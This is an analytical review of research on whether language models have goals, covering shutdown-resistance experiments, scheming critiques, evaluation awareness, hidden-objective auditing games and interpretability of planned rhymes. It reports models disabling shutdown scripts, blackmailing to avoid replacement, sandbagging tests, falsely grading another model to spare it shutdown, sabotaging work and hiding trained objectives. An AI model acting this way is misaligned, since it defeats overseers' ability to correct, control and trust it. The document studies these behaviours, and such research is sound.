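These results are strong evidence against a powerful goal of self-preservation in those models, because such a goal should have made them resist shutdown even when they had no problems left to solve. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models might still have a mild preference for staying on. Such a preference would matter only when the instructions left the models a choice, which could explain why Palisade's warning about never running again increased interference and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's did not. A commenter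 on Palisade's report told two OpenAI models, in effect, that they would earn points for solving the problems unless a shutdown was coming, in which case they would earn points for allowing it. Here too, adding the warning made no appreciable difference.

Confusion about priority is harder to separate from a goal of finishing the task. One critic of Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested that the models had recognised that staying on would help them finish, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction to stop. Like confusion, this would predict perfect compliance once the instruction is clear enough. Grok 4's behaviour is the best evidence for a goal that competes with instructions. According to Thorstad's account of Palisade's later results, a request to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told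 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task, which is hard to attribute to confusion. The rate fell to 2% only when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Nanda thinks the important distinction is between a goal the model takes from its instructions and one it carries from one situation to the next. Wanting to stay on to finish the maths problems is a goal of the first kind, and it disappears when the problems are done. Palisade's researchers also said, in the discussion of their report, that a survival drive mostly wasn't a good explanation of what they had seen. The two groups therefore disagree less about the models' goals than the titles of their write-ups suggest.

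### Newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of coding agents at work and observed how seven newer models responded. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. Delaying, refusing and carrying on all counted as non-compliance, so a model could fail to comply without interfering with its shutdown. In 63,000 trials, non-compliance averaged between 0.8% and 3.6% across three sets of coding tasks. It was at most 0.3% on every set for GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, but reached 11.7% on one set for Qwen 3.8 27B.

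The researchers first tried the same requests without giving the models a way to check them. Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of trials on a set where it always complied once it could check. So a model that carries on may doubt that the request is genuine, which is another possible explanation besides wanting to survive. Such doubt can be sensible, because a request can be fake. When the researchers hid a fake request in material the agent had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in only one. Doubt can't explain every case, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, sometimes writing that unfinished work mattered more.

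One of the six requests said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. Non-compliance was lowest for this request in all three sets of tasks. Cancelling a task, like devaluing a rat's food, makes the outcome no longer worth working for, so this result seems to favour the explanation that the agent had a goal of finishing the task. However, the request did not mention terminating the agent, so an agent with a goal of self-preservation would also have had less reason to resist it. A better test would use two requests that announce the same termination, only one of which also cancels the task.

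Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and they point out that models with goals acquired in training might resist more.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in a wider range of situations. A simulated person left an agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting deletion, reporting its own mistake or handing its work to a replacement. Any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining counted as self-preservation, whatever the reason. Fifteen models did this in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This definition is so broad that it may include reasonable behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person.

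The comparisons between similar scenarios are more informative than these totals. On a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 5% of runs when the score had no consequences, and in 24% when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion. But agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in only 10% of runs. This rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary tool (64% of runs) as when it threatened the agent itself (51%).

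The knowledge test is the best evidence here that some models act differently because their own future is at stake. In another comparison, agents resisted and cited their own fate in 10% of runs when they faced permanent deletion, and in 3% when they faced a restriction instead. They resisted and cited the task in 12% of runs in both cases. If the stated reasons were unrelated to why the agents resisted, there would be no obvious reason for only one of them to become rarer.

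This still doesn't rule out the fictional role, because a model playing a threatened machine would also fail the test more often when passing meant deletion. Models have also acted to protect one another, which self-preservation doesn't explain. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro marking another model's wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift that model's score above the shutdown threshold.

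### The comparison with talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought that apes were learning human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every session, analysed the signs statistically, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, and he may have learned only that signing a lot brought food sooner.

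In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see the same mistakes in research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want a system to have. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They complain that striking anecdotes spread without context. GPT-4 became notorious for deceiving an online worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots, but reports often omit that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and operated the website for the model.

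Summerfield and colleagues also think that many studies lack proper controls and a clear account of what would count as scheming. For example, a study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models in terms of beliefs and intentions that the experiments haven't established, as in one paper that used the word "pretending" 137 times.

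They apply this to shutdown, arguing that a model may waver if researchers tell it both to solve every problem and to let itself be shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

The dessert example shows that contradictory instructions can produce inconsistent behaviour without any hidden goal. But Palisade's result was surprising because o3 removed an obstacle by taking a step nobody had mentioned, whereas recommending either dessert directly follows an instruction. One of Palisade's researchers made a similar point to a commenter who preferred to call the behaviour a malfunction, replying that few of the many ways a system can malfunction involve disabling a shutdown mechanism. A closer control would put a harmless obstacle in the model's way, such as a program about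 to lock the file containing the remaining problems, and tell the model to let the program run. If models interfered with it as often as they interfered with shutdown, their behaviour would have little to do with survival.

Summerfield and colleagues expect some readers who worry about catastrophe to find a single case of scheming alarming enough. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repeated observations can show which. They also expect the objection that models sometimes write out their schemes in plain words. They find this suggestive, but doubt that the written reasoning fully reflects what determines the output. They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because models improve quickly, so it may sometimes be right to publish before running every control.

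Research on shutdown has since met some of these demands. Rajamanoharan and Nanda varied one condition after another, and Zhang and colleagues compared matched scenarios and defined their measure without referring to intentions, so the complaint about missing controls is less fair to this research now than it was in 2025. The complaint about vocabulary is still partly fair, because readers will naturally take "self-preservation" to mean more than a pattern of behaviour.

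### Goals and "goal-like" behaviour

In 2026, a contributor to an online forum proposed writing that a model shows "goal-like behaviour" instead of saying that it has a goal. This wording was meant to describe the practical effects, which are much the same whether or not the model has a goal, without implying anything about its inner life. A commenter asked when writers may drop the "-like". It would be odd to say that a bomb exhibited explosion-like behaviour or that a computer exhibited calculation-like behaviour.

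The contributor answered that the suffix should stay until someone has shown either that the system is capable of whatever the plain word implies, or that it has a lasting hidden memory that it can read and change. To call something deception, for instance, one would need to show that the model can represent the truth and intentionally say something else. Someone replied that current models already meet this standard, because researchers have found internal states that encode the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. The contributor then said that the standard was meant to be high and somewhat fuzzy.

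The standard is too vague for writers to know when to drop the suffix. It also favours representationalists over interpretationists, because it requires evidence about mechanism, which representationalists want and interpretationists consider unnecessary.

The suffix "-like" also doesn't help settle the main dispute about shutdown, which was over which goal the models had. "Goal-like behaviour" covers both finishing the maths problems and trying to stay switched on. It is more informative to say that a model interfered with shutdown while problems remained and complied once it had submitted its answers. This description doesn't assume any theory of goals, and readers can see from it which explanations are still possible.

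### Models that suspect a test

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous. The commenter said that if a teacher sets a quiz and tells you to let anyone who wants your pen take it, you don't hide the pen. The researchers replied that the situation was more like an escape room. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, a player will suspect that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

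Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning supports this comparison. In 33% of the runs in which it didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The same was true of 89% of the smaller number of runs in which it failed to comply despite an advance warning. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may interfere with a shutdown because it believes the user wants it to. The same action fits one goal if the model thinks the shutdown is real and another if it doesn't, as expected from the theorems about inferring goals from choices.

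A model can also behave better because it suspects that it is being tested. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Zhang and colleagues report that it did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere. However, the runs were grouped by what the model stated, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

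Anthropic has since examined the internal states of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, for signs that suspecting a test affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of these states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

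Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of test awareness by telling agents that they were in an evaluation, which reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. They infer that this awareness is unlikely to be the main cause of the behaviour. But two of the three models whose reasoning they could read already described almost every run as a test, so telling those models that they were being tested should change little. Making the situation more convincing would be more informative.

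Biyani and colleagues did this by using records of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Transcripts of tests based on real conversations scored 0.79 on average, about the same as records of ordinary use, while transcripts of tests based on standard benchmarks scored at least 0.95. This shows that the tests are less recognisable to an outside judge, but not whether the tested models suspected they were being evaluated.

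A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation may not explain its behaviour, even when the model says it does. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right as a rule for safety testing, but the attacks don't show what the model was trying to achieve. It may have had a goal that outweighed the harm, or it may have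 failed to use what it knew, like the agent that walked into walls it could correctly report.

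## A language model trained to have a hidden objective

Nobody knew in advance what the models in the shutdown experiments were trying to achieve, so the researchers had no known answer to check their conclusions against. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made such a check possible by training a model to pursue a particular objective and hide it, then asking other researchers to identify it.

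### Planting the objective

The objective concerned the reward model, a separate model that scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, such as giving high scores to flattery. A language model could therefore learn to give whatever answers the reward model scores highly, even when they are worse for users.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford University study, which listed 52 errors supposedly shared by all reward models. The errors included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal that it was doing so. Concealment also served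 the objective, because one of the invented errors was to give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flawed training might have affected the model's behaviour.

Marks and colleagues used the other five errors as a test. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to exploit these five, because it had never been rewarded for doing so. But the model did exploit them, apparently by combining information from the documents with a more general tendency to do what reward models rate highly, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats combined two things they had learned at different times.

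This is good evidence against separate habits. But the model had learned about all 52 errors from the same documents, so it may have acquired a tendency to do whatever the Oxford study listed, whether or not this would earn a high score. A tendency to seek high scores would lead to the same behaviour for every error on the list.

### Four teams

Marks and colleagues gave four teams up to three days to investigate the model, without telling them how it had been trained. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and examined its activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler patterns that researchers try to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the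 internal tools that worked in these earlier experiments did so by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data responsible. The internal evidence therefore did not give the answer by itself.

Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure can't show which mattered. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors vary in skill, that nobody can play the game again after learning the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible.

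The game was also particularly hard for the fourth team because the model had been trained not to confess. Some unusual ways of prompting it still produced the answer. One was to make the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. Another was to give it a text about an assistant that behaved strangely and let it complete a sentence about the cause. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that in the original study the first method revealed information about the reward model's errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In their own version, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both methods worked before the researchers trained the model not to confess, but almost never worked afterwards. How much the model's behaviour could reveal therefore depended on how thoroughly its designers had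 trained it to hide its objective.

### Automated auditors

Language-model agents can play the game many times, since each copy starts without knowing the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on its first hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Tools for examining activations and tools for searching the training data were both essential.

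Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two kinds of access that the human game had combined. They gave agents a tool that turns a model's activations into a written description, but no training data. These agents found the objective in 12–15% of attempts, while agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with sparse autoencoders. These rates aren't comparable with those in the 2025 study, which used a different agent.

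The tool helped agents find what the model's odd behaviours had in common, but it did not help them find significantly more of these behaviours, which they could discover by talking to the model. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read in the tool's description of the activations that this was an instance of a known reward-model bias. This result is especially relevant to goals because attributing a goal is a claim about what unites different behaviours.

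But the evidence has two weaknesses. The tool sometimes invents details, as its makers acknowledge. It also began as a copy of the model it was describing, so it had learned about the Oxford study. When it mentioned reward models, it might have been describing what the activations contained, or the activations might only have prompted it to recall the study. To help separate these explanations, researchers could test the tool on a matching model that had learned from the documents but had never been trained to exploit the errors. If the descriptions still mentioned reward models whenever chocolate appeared, they would be poor evidence of an objective.

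### When behaviour was enough

Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs have often done better with other planted behaviours. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Examining activations helped an automated auditor guess the secret, but the most effective methods in all three cases relied on supplying the first few words of a reply, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue.

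*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison using 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its success rate rose to between 52% and 58% when a second model helped it write many varied prompts for methods like Cywiński and colleagues'. No tool that examined or altered activations did as well. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly less successful on models trained more strongly against confessing. Agents misread the tools' output or followed false leads.

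Auditors had different tasks in the two comparisons. Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* are tendencies, such as flattering users or criticising proposals to regulate AI, which an auditor can describe after seeing enough examples. The auditors in Marks and colleagues' game already had plenty of strange behaviour to examine, but they had to explain it, and no single behaviour revealed the explanation. It is therefore unsurprising that conversation did relatively well in *AuditBench* and that internal evidence was more useful in the game.

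*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) shows that how useful internal evidence is also depends on how truthfully a model explains itself. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about some of the ten facts supplied. An automated auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When a model was trained to explain its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. When a model was trained to give a false explanation or none, some internal methods, which measured how strongly each fact influenced the decision, improved the auditor's accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Other methods gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly detected which facts the model had read.

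Behaviour can also be enough to reveal a model's objective when the model doesn't try to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two that had no such training. A researcher who read records of automated tests classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own summaries and scores identified only one saboteur, because thousands of less serious incidents obscured the evidence about the others. The saboteurs were easy to recognise from the right records, since one had disabled a safety monitor it was supposed to repair and another had written in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage. Models that do try to hide something can be harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025)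 found that neither behavioural tests nor examining the models' internals could reliably identify models trained to conceal their abilities.

### How far planted behaviours can be trusted as a test

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know what their tools should find, but planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how well tools that examine a model's internals worked varied greatly with the training method. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into a model's ordinary training instead of adding it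 afterwards, and mixing it in is probably closer to how unwanted goals would arise in practice.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some publicly released models of this kind had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation, which would unfairly disadvantage an auditor who relies on conversation. They list Marks and colleagues' study among those that reported how often the model showed the planted behaviour, but not whether it had kept its other abilities or whether training had left obvious traces in its activations.

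One way to avoid these problems is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected responses and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produces a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" in the code had evidently misled it, because it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

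Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped to find planted behaviours. One of these tools produces written descriptions, which usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But in cases where the edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the descriptions attributed the behaviour to that part of the prompt.

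This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to learn a model's goals by reading its activations. It is weaker evidence about interventions on activations, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because a predictor could have used them to run something close to the real experiment. They also judged success by behaviour, so an internal finding that correctly identified a goal but didn't help predict the effect of a particular edit would not have counted.

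### What counted as the right answer

Marks and colleagues judged the teams against what they had trained the model to do. Under the standard that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote for automated auditors, a report succeeded if it established that the model knew about reward models' errors as a documented phenomenon. An auditor could establish this by finding suitable evidence in the activations or by finding the documents in the training data. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

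An auditor who finds these documents learns something important about how the model came to behave as it does. But the documents only show what the designers meant the model to learn, which may differ from what it did learn. If the auditors agree with the designers about the objective, they have recovered the designers' intentions. Had the training produced a slightly different objective from the intended one, the auditors could have won the game and still been wrong about the model.

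For an interpretationist, the model's behaviour is the evidence that it had the intended objective. The hypothesis that it tries to please reward models replaces a list of 52 tendencies with a single one, and it predicted five behaviours that nobody had rewarded. Interpretationists look for this kind of simplicity and predictive success, but the hypothesis that the model does whatever the Oxford study lists is about as simple and made the same predictions.

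A representationalist will want to know what inside the model produced the behaviours. In the replication, researchers found a pattern of activations that appeared both when the model exploited various errors, for instance by recommending films or adding needless decimal places, and when it processed the documents about those errors. This suggests that the behaviours share something internally. However, the same pattern appeared in the original Llama model when it processed text about chemistry and technology, so it is unclear what the pattern represents. Researchers would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the model stopped exploiting the errors to find out whether it causes the behaviour.

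### Training history as evidence

The designers' knowledge of how they trained a system is a third kind of evidence, besides its behaviour and mechanism. The training history records what the system learned from and what its trainers rewarded.

Behavioural tests often depend on evidence about training. That the model exploited five more errors was informative only because Marks and colleagues knew they had rewarded it for exploiting the other 47 and not these. Adams and Dickinson's conclusion about habit also depended on knowing how their rats had been trained. For the coding agent, a training record would show whether it had ever passed the tests without fixing the program, or fixed the program without passing the tests.

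But training a system towards an objective doesn't guarantee that it will acquire that objective. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a well-known example in which an artificial agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right, which had always led to the coin, rather than to seek the coin itself.

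Researchers replicating Marks and colleagues' model tried two methods for the second stage of training, both starting from a model that had already learned from the documents. One method trained the model to prefer whichever of two answers exploited more errors. The other trained it to imitate answers that exploited many errors. The researchers intended both methods to instil the same objective, but only the first produced a model that exploited the errors held back for testing. A description of their aim would therefore not distinguish the two models.

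Training histories are also hard to use in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their agents did worse with all of the training data than with only the data from the first stage, because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and searched there. A commercial model's training data is much larger and may contain no document that describes the model's objective.

A model can also acquire an objective that nobody meant to give it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during training to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They asked whether the model was trying to do what its developers wanted or what the *grader*, the automated process that scored its work, would reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both objectives lead to the same behaviour and scores,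 so researchers can't tell them apart from the training record or ordinary tests.

Their method is similar to the experiment with two copies of a coding agent inspired by the rat studies. They trained one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. When the copies were made from a version of the model from late in training, the first broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

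Unlike devaluation, this experiment changed the model's beliefs about which action would earn the reward, not the value of the reward. The result is hard to explain by habit, because the two copies had the same history of rewards and differed only in the documents. The grader's influence also appears to have grown during training. In related coding tests, documents about the grader's preferences had an increasing effect as training went on, while the effect of documents that contrasted the preferences of other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

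However, the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before learning from any documents, so the documents saying that the grader rewards task completion did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that both sets of documents encouraged honesty by drawing attention to it.

The same experiment could help settle what Marks and colleagues' model had learned. Researchers could train one copy on documents reporting that reward models no longer favour chocolate, and another on matching documents about a different error. The first copy should stop adding chocolate if it wants high scores, but continue if it merely follows the original list. If it stopped, it might want high scores for their own sake, or only because they protect some other goal from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues'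 measure doesn't distinguish between these, since in both cases the model does whatever it believes the grader will reward.

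## A rhyme chosen in advance: looking for goals inside a model

The researchers who replicated Marks and colleagues' model found a pattern of activations common to several of its odd behaviours, but did not show that the pattern caused them. Anthropic's researchers have tested whether activations cause a much smaller choice, the rhyme at the end of a line of verse.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have picked "rabbit" first and composed a line that led there. The couplet fits both explanations. The researchers expected to find improvisation.

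### Finding the rhyme and changing it

To make the model's activations easier to interpret, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of its computation using 30 million *features*. A feature is a pattern that is inactive most of the time and often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They could trace which features had contributed to a particular word. Because the imitation is imperfect, a trace is only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by changing that model's activations.

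The researchers worked back from "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and added one for "green", which they had found in a different poem. The model became likely to end the next line with "green". The same change had no effect at any other position, so it was not simply making the model more inclined to write "green" at every point.

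The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features had promoted "like", which starts the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also added either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

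This is close to the most informative experiment one could run on the coding agent, which would be to change its candidate goal without changing its instructions. The model also reached the same word in different ways. In a poem about boxes of books, it got to "rabbit" by describing stories that make pages hop and bounce.

However, neither "rabbit" nor "green" rhymes with "light". A poet who had chosen a word for its sound would drop it once they noticed it didn't rhyme, but the model kept writing towards it. The researchers may have added the feature so strongly that it overwhelmed everything else. Still, the result is no evidence that the model checks whether the planned word rhymes.

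Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or their method may have missed the plan.

### Why it is not enough to read the plan

A probe could have detected the coming rhyme at the line break without showing that the model used it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested both whether the rhyme could be detected and whether the model used it, in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. In all three, a simple probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more easily in larger models. Ma and Rui then copied activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the rhyme changed. Of the more than ten model sizes they studied, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on the information at the line break.

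A probe could predict how the second line of a couplet will end even if the model has no plan for that line. The second line has to rhyme with the first, so the probe may only be detecting the model's record of how the first line ended.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes the same problem in a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet a probe could decode from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The activations might have held only a record of the moves, from which the probe computed the board. Researchers ruled this out by editing the activations to represent a different board, after which the network chose moves that suited the edited board. The grid maps decoded in the maze experiments never passed a test like this.

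*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* includes the requirement in its definition of planning, by which a model plans only if one internal representation helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a" before that word. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) also compared several models and found planning mechanisms similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

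The poetry result is therefore good evidence that one model sometimes plans a rhyme, but much weaker evidence about language models in general. Newer models may plan more often. The researchers who used the stricter definition could elicit some planning by steering models towards particular rhymes, and this planning increased with model size.

### Is the planned word an intention?

The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared the state behind the rhyme with human intentions. In an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*, he explains five properties that philosophers associate with intentions and asks how far states in language models share them.

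The first is a *directive function*. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match the contents of the fridge, while an intention to put beer in the fridge is supposed to change them. The "rabbit" state seems to be directive, because it makes the line end with "rabbit". But much of a model's training is predicting text that people have already written. When the model reads someone else's poem, the same state could be a guess about how the next line will end, which is more like a belief. The guess helps cause the ending it predicts only when the model is writing the poem.

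How a model was trained matters if a state's function depends on its history, as the heart's does. If training preserved the "rabbit" state only because it helped the model predict other people's poems, then guiding the model's own writing would be a side effect. Later training, which rewards the model for writing good answers, could give such states a directive function. Williams concludes that they may have this function in some models and not in others.

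Intentions can also concern the distant future, as when someone intends to retire in thirty years. In the couplet, the model had the rhyme ready six words ahead. According to Friedman and Duede, the evidence Williams reviews includes states that concern text at least ten tokens away. The coding agent would have to keep its goal through eleven attempts and thousands of tokens, and the poetry experiment does not show that a model can do that.

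The third property is *abstraction*. Someone who intends to find a well-paid job has left open which job and how to get it. The planned rhyme is fairly abstract, since it leaves the rest of the line open, but Williams also gives a better example. Todd and colleagues gave models pairs of opposites such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", then a single word such as "up", and the models answered "down". They identified the pattern of activations responsible. They then gave a model the word "common" with no examples and added the pattern while it processed the word. The model answered "rare". The pattern evidently represented the task of finding an opposite, whatever the word.

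Williams thinks the states in language models differ most from human intentions in *commitment*. An intention settles a choice. Someone may want both to eat a cake and to lose weight, but once they intend to eat the cake, they won't reconsider without a reason. In the model, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and both influenced the line. Because the software picks words partly at random, the same model could end the line with "rabbit" on one run and "habit" on another.

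Friedman and Duede reply that people also plan with alternatives in mind. A sensible planner often carries out plan A in a way that keeps plan B available, so the model could be committed to the first word even if a second one influences it. They are right, but their reply gives no reason to think the model is committed.

Researchers could look for commitment by replacing the model's opening words, halfway through the line, with "His hunger was a daily", which makes "habit" the easier ending. If the "rabbit" state is only a prediction, the model should now predict "habit". If it is more like an intention, the model should sometimes still end the line with "rabbit", perhaps by writing "His hunger was a daily trial for a rabbit". A person might switch to "habit" too, so the researchers would have to measure how much easier the alternative must become before the model abandons its first choice.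 The experiment would also help with the question about function, by helping to show whether the state influences the words that follow, as an intention should, or adapts to the words already on the page, as a prediction should.

Finally, intentions guide further *planning*. Someone who intends to travel next summer has a reason to buy tickets and to turn down invitations for the same dates. The model shows something like the first pattern. The need for a certain sound activated words with that sound, and one of those words led to a comparison that prepared for it. There is less evidence of the second, since activating "rabbit" did not rule out "habit".

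In the abstract of the underlying paper, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams writes that the states resemble intentions in many respects, some of them surprising, but differ in important ways. That seems right about intentions, but a goal may require less. The "rabbit" state arguably meets the representationalist standard, since it represents the outcome and helps to bring it about. No one has shown that the model also makes the comparison Okasha described, between the end point and the present condition.

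### From internal states to desires

Goldstein and Levinstein use findings like these in a more general argument about whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into two questions, whether models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They argue that language models meet every condition that different philosophical theories set for representations. On these theories, a representation should carry information about the world, affect what the system does and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Its structure should mirror that of what it represents, and it should have arisen through some process of selection. In models trained only on text, for example, the similarities between internal states for colour words partly match the similarities people see between the colours. Training is a process of selection,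 and experiments such as those on Othello and poetry show that internal states also influence behaviour.

But a system could represent the world in great detail without wanting anything. A desire also has to dispose the system to act. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to want something is to be inclined to do what would usually achieve it if one's beliefs were true. They doubt that current evidence shows language models have such dispositions. A model on its own only produces text, which at first seems a poor way to carry out complex actions. Its behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but they do not think this evidence is decisive.

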